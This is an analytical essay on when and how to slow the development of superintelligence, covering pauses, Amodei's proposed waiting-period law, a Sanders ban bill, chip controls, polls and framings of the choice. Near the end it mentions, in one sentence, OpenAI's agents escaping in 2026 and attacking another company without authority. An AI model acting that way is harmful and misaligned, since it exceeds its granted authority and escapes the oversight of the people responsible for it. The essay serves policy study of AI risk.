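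A temporary lead can also be enough if it lasts until people have made the choice permanent. In the table, a safer design that starts twice as useful as agents stays ahead for six years. If countries could agree on and enforce limits on agents within five years, the faster growth of agents wouldn't matter. But lock-in can favour either path, and a government that used agents to secure its own power within three years would close off the safer design before those limits were in place.

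MacAskill sees some hope for a deliberate slowdown. He expects most leaders in the United States and China to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, because people already at the top have a lot to lose from such upheaval. If one country sped up, the other would also probably notice and could respond, which makes it easier to keep cooperating. But he thinks laws that slow improvements in software will be hard to enforce.

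Limits on agents alone may be even harder to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether those chips are running Scientist AI or an agent built from it. A government that can't tell the two apart may have to slow both, and redirection would then also delay AI's benefits.

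## Why real policies change more than the date

The models of the best arrival date assume that a planner can choose it. Bostrom drops that assumption in the "Theory of second best" section of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The phrase comes from economics, where it means that when one part of an ideal policy is unattainable, moving closer to the ideal in other parts can make things worse. Nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and the people with some influence over it want different dates. The ideal date may be unattainable, or attainable only by methods that could easily produce a much worse date. Anything people do to change the date will also have other effects, which can matter more than the date.

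### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or even just a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve relocation, militarisation, lost credibility, enforcement powers or permanence.

If one country stops its developers, others may carry on, and some work may continue in secret. The world would then get superintelligence at about the same time, but from less scrupulous companies or less cooperative governments. A treaty doesn't necessarily solve this, because each government could gain by cheating while the others comply. Accusations of cheating could also start a conflict.

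A national pause might exempt the armed forces. Researchers and chips could then move from civilian companies to military projects, with less public oversight, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A political leader might also find it easier to use the resulting systems in a coup. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could intensify the race by convincing governments that AI is strategically important.

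Pausing too early might persuade people that pauses are pointless, so they refuse a later one that would help. Ignored warnings can discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows. A campaign might also attract extremists, or provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers.

A government that enforces a long pause must be able to find and stop hidden training runs. Bostrom worries that the agencies it creates to do this could move society towards totalitarianism. Badly designed rules could also lead companies to put their effort into paperwork and do little to make their systems safer.

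A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date comes, people might choose to wait a little longer, and do the same at the next date. This could happen even if everyone acted consistently, because if the officials in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the date.

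His remaining worries include overhang, a recession that makes people fight harder over what they have, and longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

### How likely are these harms?

A long list of possible harms doesn't show that a pause would probably backfire. If each of the 14 had an independent 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 13 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be 77 per cent. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how probable they are. Some of them also exclude each other. For example, a pause that fails because development continues abroad can't also deprive the world of superintelligence forever.

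Each harm also has to be compared with what would happen without the policy. Governments already compete over AI and want it for their armed forces, so only the extra militarisation a pause causes should count against it.

A 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments provides a little evidence about credibility. The leading companies carried on. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By Bostrom's reasoning, this premature and unsuccessful call should have made later ones less persuasive. Yet three years later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. The faster progress and alarming incidents of 2026 probably explain most of that change, and one case can't show that false alarms are harmless.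 But it suggests that people can change their minds about slowing down when the evidence changes.

Advocates of a pause can also design it to avoid some of these problems. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, for example, American developers would resume work if China refused a deal, so they wouldn't sit idle while Chinese developers overtook them. But according to Lifland, the group's main goal is to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If every major country joined and that confidence never came, the pause could become the permanent ban Bostrom fears.

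Bostrom accepts that a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it fails. Governments and companies might fund more safety research because it seems more acceptable than a pause, and the world might prepare more seriously for AGI.

### Who does the pausing?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the simplest, a company that is ahead uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This doesn't require a new enforcement agency, and the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very strong, the competitor might agree to stop too. But leads are now only a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

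A government moratorium can last longer, but it adds the dangers of bureaucracy, militarisation and a coup by the country's own leaders. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for technical reasons can end it when those reasons no longer apply, whereas a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful may keep it in place too long. A government could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard, which might be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

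An international ban with good verification would leave less room for military exemptions and secret national projects. It would also be the most likely to last forever, since no country would be left where development could continue. Its enforcement system might also become oppressive. If verification were weak, development would continue only in countries that refused to join or cheated. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement in which the United States and China, if they were almost level in AI development, would suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

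These comparisons make the shortest and weakest pause look the safest, partly because Bostrom lists the side effects of each pause but not how much safety work people could do during it. If alignment takes years, a company that stops for three months avoids the dangers of a moratorium but doesn't solve alignment.

### Taking a policy apart

One way to evaluate a policy is to estimate five effects separately, each against the default trajectory. The table does this for an imaginary one-year national ban on large civilian training runs.

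| What changes | How the ban could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Dangerous AI arrives later | New medicines arrive later |
| The order of technologies | Engineers repair software before a stronger model can attack it | New biological weapons arrive before AI that could help defend against them |
| Who leads | Foreign companies have fewer American advances to copy | Foreign companies or the armed forces overtake civilian developers |
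| What people do with the time | Companies move engineers to alignment | Engineers leave for secret military projects |
| Later options | Inspectors gain experience that makes a longer pause possible | Voters see no benefit and reject another pause |

The ban would almost certainly delay civilian AI, but its other effects could be good or bad, and they can outweigh the delay. On the curve from the earlier sections, where the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, moving a launch from five years away to six reduces the risk from 29.5 to 26.6 per cent. Suppose the ban also drives work into secret projects where safety researchers can't share their results, and the risk then falls by only 8 per cent a year. After six years the risk would be 30.3 per cent, higher than the 29.5 per cent without the delay. The extra year reduces the risk only if the risk falls by more than about 8.4 per cent a year.

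### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A much stronger model could not help to improve its successors until after a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The fifth part, according to Common Dreams, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

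The waiting period's effect on the date is the easiest to estimate. Lifland estimates a delay of two to five months, depending on the milestone. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is this small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

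Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, the waiting period would provide only a fraction of that, and it might start too late. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now all expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Amodei himself says that passing laws can take time (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). If Congress took a year to act and regulators took another six months to write the rules, companies might automate AI research before the waiting period took effect.

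The waiting period could matter more for who uses a new model first. It restricts using the model for work that makes later models more capable, so safety researchers could start using it at once. If a company finished a much stronger model every four months and the wait was two months, its safety researchers would have a better research assistant than its capability researchers half the time. This advantage would shrink if companies relabelled capability work as safety work, which is easy when a technique serves both purposes.

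How the wait affects who leads depends on details the outline leaves open. The wait would limit how a company uses its model internally, but the company could apparently still sell access. A Chinese developer might then use an American model to help build its own next model before American companies could legally do the same. Regulators could prevent this by delaying the public release too, and ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead or even widen it.

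The law might be most valuable for what it makes possible later. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and Lifland thinks even Anthropic's own 14-day experiment is good practice. Evaluators inside the companies could report whether everyone was complying, and any longer slowdown would require that kind of reporting.

A government power to block models could delay AI by years or not at all, depending on how often officials used it. Lifland supports this power but expects officials' decisions to be contested because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure more easily than a model's safety.

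Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that any company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. He also reports that evaluators aren't getting everything an employee would see, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

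Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he thinks a halt is a bad goal or objects only to what would happen if some countries refused to join.

### Is it regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics make two versions of this charge against Amodei.

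In one version, large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, is quoted by Freedom Bunker as saying that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut others out. This charge looks fairly weak against Anthropic's actual proposal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so a small start-up would be exempt. A waiting period would also hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it would give rivals time to catch up.

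Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and this is harder to answer. Amodei does want a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process helps when officials make mistakes, but does less to restrain a government that wants to punish a company or take control of its models.

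The other version of the charge is that regulation lets companies carry on as they would have anyway, but with official approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so judging models case by case could give dangerous work a "stamp of approval". An approved company might then reassure investors and the public more easily, so the law could speed AI up.

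Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI supports many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. In his essay, however, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

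### Asking for brakes

Fortune (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees, as carefully worded and slightly vague. As Mowshowitz notes, the signatories want to prepare tools for slowing AI but don't ask anyone to slow down now. The request therefore has almost no direct effect on the date, and most of its value depends on whether governments use the tools later.

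Suppose the tools would raise the chance of a well-timed one-year delay from 5 to 15 per cent. On the usual curve, with the launch five years away, that delay would reduce the risk by about 3 percentage points, so building the tools would reduce the risk by about 0.3 points on average. The estimate would be lower if the tools also made a badly timed or badly run pause more likely.

The letter avoids some of the dangers on Bostrom's list. Its signatories can't lose much credibility over a premature pause, because they haven't called for one. But if a system can slow AI development everywhere, a government might also use it against political opponents or foreign competitors. Engineers could reduce that danger by building devices that reveal only whether a data centre is training a large model, not what the model is for.

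The government may not want the tools at all. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules in place. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

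The bill's effect on the date depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both texts also cover AI capable of taking power from humanity. A model that equals a typical office worker at many tasks might fall under the earlier wording but not the later one. The ban could therefore stop systems that are years away, or ones very close to what companies already sell.

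The pause on advanced AI would last until the department existed, had hired its scientists and had written its rules. That could take a year or several, and opponents in Congress could extend the pause by withholding money.

The bill combines two of Bostrom's cases, because it begins as a national moratorium and directs the United States to seek international agreements. If other countries refused, foreign developers could take the lead. If they agreed, the main danger would be that the ban became permanent, which is what the sponsors intend. Someone who accepts Bostrom's calculations about people alive now would regard a permanent ban as a terrible loss. The sponsors could answer that a later Congress can repeal the law, whereas human extinction is irreversible. Repeal would be harder if the ban were also part of a treaty with many members.

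Casar says the bill would also immediately halt dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in building new AI. A halt to AI that builds AI would do much more than a 60-to-90-day wait. It would keep people involved in every generation of models, but it would prevent companies from handing safety research to AI systems, which some of their plans assume they will do.

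Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. Even so, the Los Angeles Times reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

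A bill with little chance of passing can still have effects. It may make Amodei's plan look moderate and therefore easier to accept, which would be one of the good side effects Bostrom mentions. It might also turn AI safety into one party's cause, which could lead the other party to reject even modest rules.

### Chips rented abroad

A measure can affect the timing of AI even if the people proposing it care mainly about something else. Bostrom's examples are limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to dismiss workers. All of these would probably slow AI slightly, so judging them partly involves deciding whether a slower pace is desirable.

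Chinese companies rent some of their computing power abroad, and ChinaTalk notes that they could soon lose this access.

A rule that cut it off would mainly affect who leads. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the rule halved Chinese companies' computing power, it might eventually add about three months to the American lead, before allowing for what Chinese companies learn by following American ones.

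The rule could either hasten or delay the world's first superintelligence. Chinese companies would lose their rented chips and progress more slowly. If American companies took over those chips, the leading developers would speed up slightly. A longer lead would also let American companies slow down for longer without falling behind, but the rule wouldn't require them to.

Such a rule could also affect whether the two countries can agree to slow down together. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. Doing both may be possible, since in September the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, when chip export controls were already in force. But a government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind has less reason to trust its rival's proposals for a pause. If making AI very safe takes many years of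 slowdown, as Lifland expects, three extra months of lead wouldn't make up for losing an agreement.

### Do testing and security delay AI anyway?

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for AI models, much as aircraft must pass inspections before they fly. The Decoder lists four risks that outside testers would examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The testing is meant to find dangerous models, and a model that passes could in principle go on sale on its original date.

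Whether testing delays AI depends largely on when the tests happen. Suppose outside tests take six weeks and a company can't sell a model until they are finished. Customers get each model six weeks late, but the company can use it to build the next one in the meantime. After ten generations, customers are still only six weeks behind. If the company has to pass the tests before using the model internally, each generation starts later and the delays accumulate, as they do under a waiting period. Amodei's November outline requires a risk assessment before internal use, so a slow assessment could become an unplanned second waiting period.

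Tests can also bring a launch forward, as in some scenarios of Bostrom's testing model. A company that would otherwise hold back an AI model for six months out of uncertainty might release it after two months if outside testers found no problem.

Security measures have already caused delays. Tech Trenches reports that the training delay Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing was meant to improve protection against theft. According to Fortune, export controls also forced the company to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, and officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. The restrictions kept working models from customers, but there is no sign that they stopped either company from developing new ones.

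Better security can also give a developer more time to be careful. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival, and a theft of its model would halve that lead. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft, the developer keeps a lead of four and a half months instead of three. The developer releases its next model later, but it can pause for longer before launching anything dangerous.

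## How the way the choice is posed changes what is recommended

At a DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier AI models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain implant company, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Both could be right, since Hendrycks was worried about more powerful models and Hodak about what it would take to stop people from building them, so agreeing with both doesn't settle whether to support a pause.

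People who disagree about the facts can also give similar advice. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who wrote the Mechanize essay with two others. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil at about 20 per cent. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a good outcome depends on a global treaty.

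### Is AI developing too fast?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans polled said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The main result doesn't seem to depend much on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same share, 63 per cent, for a February survey in which people could also say they weren't sure. When Fox News asked voters in January about the use of AI instead of its development, 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly.

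The size of a minority is less reliable. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent weren't sure, and only 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five, but many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37 per cent did in one Pew survey.

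A question about speed can't show how much slower people want AI to go, or why. The Los Angeles Times article quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take jobs like his, and a teacher in Utah who worries about AI's effects on children. Delaying superintelligence would do little to address either concern if the AI that worries them already exists.

The question also leaves out other things people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government can do both if China slows down too or if the American lead is long enough, but otherwise it has to choose.

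Poll questions are more informative when they name a cost. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed and fewer rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This large majority for caution does not imply majority support for any particular law, because voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI: 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

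### Five ways to help a ship

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares the world to a ship in Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*. He describes five ways to help the people on board, and the table applies these five ways to AI.

| Approach | On the ship | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Reach the current destination faster | Build better models and get them into more hospitals |
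| Steering | Head for a better destination | Develop alignment methods before superintelligence |
| Anchoring | Hold the ship in place | Keep AI out of schools |
| Equity | Make relations on board fairer | Share AI's profits with people who lose their jobs |
| Mutiny | Change who runs the ship and how | Take AI companies into public ownership |

People with these different reasons for acting can support the same policy. A one-year pause might attract a steerer who wants time for alignment research, an anchorer who dislikes the changes AI brings, and a mutineer who wants to weaken the companies. They would disagree about what to do when the year ended. The steerer would want to resume once the research was ready, but the anchorer would want another year.

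Karnofsky thinks people choose between these approaches partly based on how they read history. He finds it suspicious that many enthusiasts for rowing have become rich from it, and he can't fully explain why more wealth and technology should make life better. But life has improved for most people over the past 200 years, so he expects rowing to keep helping for at least a few decades, though he is much less sure of this if progress accelerates dramatically. He thinks equity has a very good record, including civil rights and social safety nets. He is sceptical of anchoring, except as a request for gradual change. He is also sceptical of mutiny, because sudden upheavals have usually made societies worse.

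Steering has a poor record. Karnofsky knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years ahead and successfully changed it. Communist governments claimed to be heading for a specific utopia, with terrible results. Others have suggested more hopeful examples to him, such as early action to protect the ozone layer and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

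He still favours steering, because he thinks advanced AI and climate change are easier to foresee than most past upheavals were. That argument has become stronger for AI, since preparing for something that forecasters expect in 2027 doesn't require looking 20 years ahead. However, foreseeing a danger is easier than avoiding it without causing another, as Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire suggests. The scope of the steering seems to matter too. Protecting the ozone layer mostly meant replacing one group of chemicals, whereas communist planners tried to redesign whole economies. By that standard, inspecting data centres is safer than choosing the values of a future civilisation.

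The comparison with a ship also makes speed and direction look more separate than they are. A ship going twice as fast has half as long to turn before it reaches a rock, so slowing down can help it steer clear. Karnofsky also compares the world to a single ship, but AI developers are more like a fleet of competing ships, and a developer that slows down alone may just let a more reckless one take the lead.

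### Six ways to pose the choice

The table lists six common ways to frame the choice about AI.

| Framing | Question | What it leaves out | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower | Should AI progress speed up or slow down? | Which AI, who builds it, and how people use the time | Slow down, from people who mainly fear AI; speed up, from people who mainly expect cures and wealth |
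| Launch or never launch | Is superintelligence better than none? | The option of waiting until it is safer | Launch, if the gains look vast; never, if any serious risk of extinction is unacceptable |
| A race between states | Which country will be ahead? | Dangers that both countries share, and agreements between them | Speed up at home and restrict the rival's chips |
| Which technologies first | Which defences must exist before dangerous AI does? | Dangers nobody has foreseen | Pay for defences, and delay AI if they are late |
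| What kind of future | Who will have power, and what will they do with it? | Whether anyone can still influence this | Spread power widely and work on AI's values |
| Absorbing shocks | How well can society limit the damage when something goes wrong? | A first failure that nobody survives | Build early-warning systems, spread AI widely and avoid bans |

Changing the available options can reverse the recommendation even when the facts stay the same. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, people alive now should accept a superintelligence with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if the only alternative is never to have one. If they can wait, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years before launching it.

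Narayanan and Kapoor ask how well society can absorb shocks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does. They prefer this to weighing probabilities because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the cards, but AI risk has no comparable record or precise model. In a later guide, they add that resilience also matters for harms spread thinly across society.

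Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. They also doubt that organisations will give a misaligned AI consequential decisions, because they will test it on less important work first. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 weakens this argument, since the agents attacked another company without anyone having given them the authority to do so.

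The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. More evidence about jobs in 2035 wouldn't settle this disagreement about which question matters.

### Who is choosing?

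Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government that cares who wins can reach a different answer from a planner who cares about the whole world, even if the two agree on every risk.

In a hypothetical example, a government assigns a value of 100 to a future in which its own country is first to build a safe superintelligence, 40 to one in which its rival is first, and 0 to a catastrophe. A world planner assigns 100 to a safe superintelligence whichever country builds it.

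| Choice | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of being first, if there is no catastrophe | Value to the government | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 30% | 50% | 49 | 70 |
| The government slows down alone | 28% | 10% | 33 | 72 |
| Both slow down | 10% | 50% | 63 | 90 |

An official who considers only whether the country should slow down alone will decide against it, but one who considers a joint slowdown will decide to seek it. The planner would slightly prefer even a lone slowdown to a race. If the rival slowed down, the government would get 68 by continuing to race and 63 by keeping the agreement. The rival has the same incentive to keep racing, so both would need a way to detect cheating.

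A laboratory has less control than a government over when advanced AI arrives. It can postpone its own model, but the effect depends on what its rivals do. 80,000 Hours reports that, under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Amodei therefore divides his September plan by who can carry out each step. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries can agree to limit the rate of progress, but some forms of agreement raise legal problems and need government support. Only governments can seek a global arrangement.

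An individual donor may have little use for the planner's best date. On the usual curve, the best launch is about 9 years away if only people alive now count, and may be about 38 years away if the aim is humanity's survival. A donor who expects a launch in five years doesn't need to choose between these views, because a slightly later launch is better on both. She would need to choose only if she expected the launch between 9 and 38 years from now.

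Even if she knows the best date, she still doesn't know what her money can achieve. With the launch five years away, delaying it by one hour would reduce the risk by about 3.5 in a million on this curve. A gift of $1 million would be a bargain if it bought that hour. But she can't use the model to predict whether a campaign would delay the launch by an hour, do nothing or provoke a race that brings it forward.

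A donor with $1 million has to consider what other donors are doing. Suppose she thinks the ideal split is 70 per cent for slowing AI and 30 per cent for preparing for it, but other donors already spend 90 per cent on slowing it. She should give all her money to preparation, even though she thinks slowing AI deserves more overall. A researcher also has to consider skills, since an expert on vaccines may be of little use in a campaign for a treaty.

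### Planning for a date nobody knows

Donors and researchers can also treat the date as outside their control and prepare for it. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that they should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, but he gives an 80 per cent chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away.

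A single date hides most of this uncertainty. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his forecast at the time Ord wrote, in March 2026, implied a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI arriving during the current presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent after that. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

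Ord warns officials against using uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until transformative AI has almost arrived.

Ord recommends a *hedge*, meaning that early arrival should get somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, but that specialists in AI risk may do too much and neglect work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It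 now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have.

He illustrates the trade-off with a book that would take about five years to have much effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. By Kokotajlo's November estimate, it would probably keep less than half. Even that loss needn't rule the book out, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. But early work on AI safety has another advantage, since fewer people are doing it now than will be later.

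A long wait would also change which plans make sense. By 2035, the United States will have a different president, China may make far better chips of its own, and today's leading AI companies may have collapsed. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on who is in charge now.

This advice suits a group better than one person. A foundation could make six grants for work that should produce results within three years and four for work that takes ten. A student can't hedge by doing part of a doctorate, but can choose one on a topic that the rest of the field is neglecting.

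*AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, instead recommends ways to delay superintelligence. Planners like Ord's can use a good forecast to judge how likely a five-year project is to finish in time, but campaigners also need evidence of how much a new law would delay superintelligence, which the forecast doesn't provide. Success in one kind of work can still help the other. If a campaign raised the chance that AI takes more than five years to arrive from 80 to 86 per cent, the expected value of Ord's book would rise by 7.5 per cent.

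### Actions that help whatever the date

People who can't agree on the best date might still agree on actions that would help in any case. Narayanan and Kapoor call some policies "no regret" because they should help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an uncontrollable superintelligence. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

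"Accelerating, Delaying or Redirecting AI" questions whether compromise will work on the most divisive policies. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, spreads power but could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. The table gives invented values for each policy.

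| Policy | If AI becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful models | +10 | −6 |
| Encourage open models | −10 | +6 |
| Half of each | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning systems | +2 | +2 |

The compromise achieves nothing in either case, while the early-warning systems help a little in both. But someone who puts the chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence at 80 per cent would expect restrictions to be worth 6.8, more than three times as much as the warning systems. She should support both restrictions and warning systems if she can, because she would lose a lot by supporting only what everyone accepts. Amodei expressed a similar frustration in June 2026, writing that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on keeping options open through transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs.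 He said these measures were not enough but had felt like all that was possible.

Most of these actions also affect the timing of AI. Export controls change who leads. A transparency law might reveal a dangerous incident and lead to a pause, or it might reassure investors and bring in more money. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to encourage software companies to use AI for defence. If those companies spent an extra $10 billion a year on AI and developers put half of it into their next models, a policy meant for protection would add $5 billion a year to the race to develop AI.

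Advice to improve resilience can also come with advice that speeds AI up. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where *diffusion* means the spread of AI through the economy. Promoting diffusion brings deployment forward, and it may bring later capabilities forward too by increasing developers' income. It could still be good advice, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast has a reason to resist promoting diffusion.

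### "Steer, don't slow"

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He thought the forces behind progress were too powerful to stop, but that people could change the order in which they built things, which applications they chose and how they introduced AI to society. Seventeen months later, he asked the industry to slow down.

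Critics of "steer, don't slow" say it avoids a hard choice. Suppose the research needed to steer safely will take six years, and dangerous AI is four years away. People then have to make the research 50 per cent faster, delay the AI by two years, or let it arrive before the research is finished. Anyone who calls for steering but rejects any delay is relying on faster research or accepting the danger, and should say which.

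Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues more bluntly that failing to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping too much of it. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks society would probably remember something as valuable as safe AI and return to it. Her comparison will persuade only people who already think the danger is real, and it doesn't address those who would die of ordinary diseases before AI development resumed.

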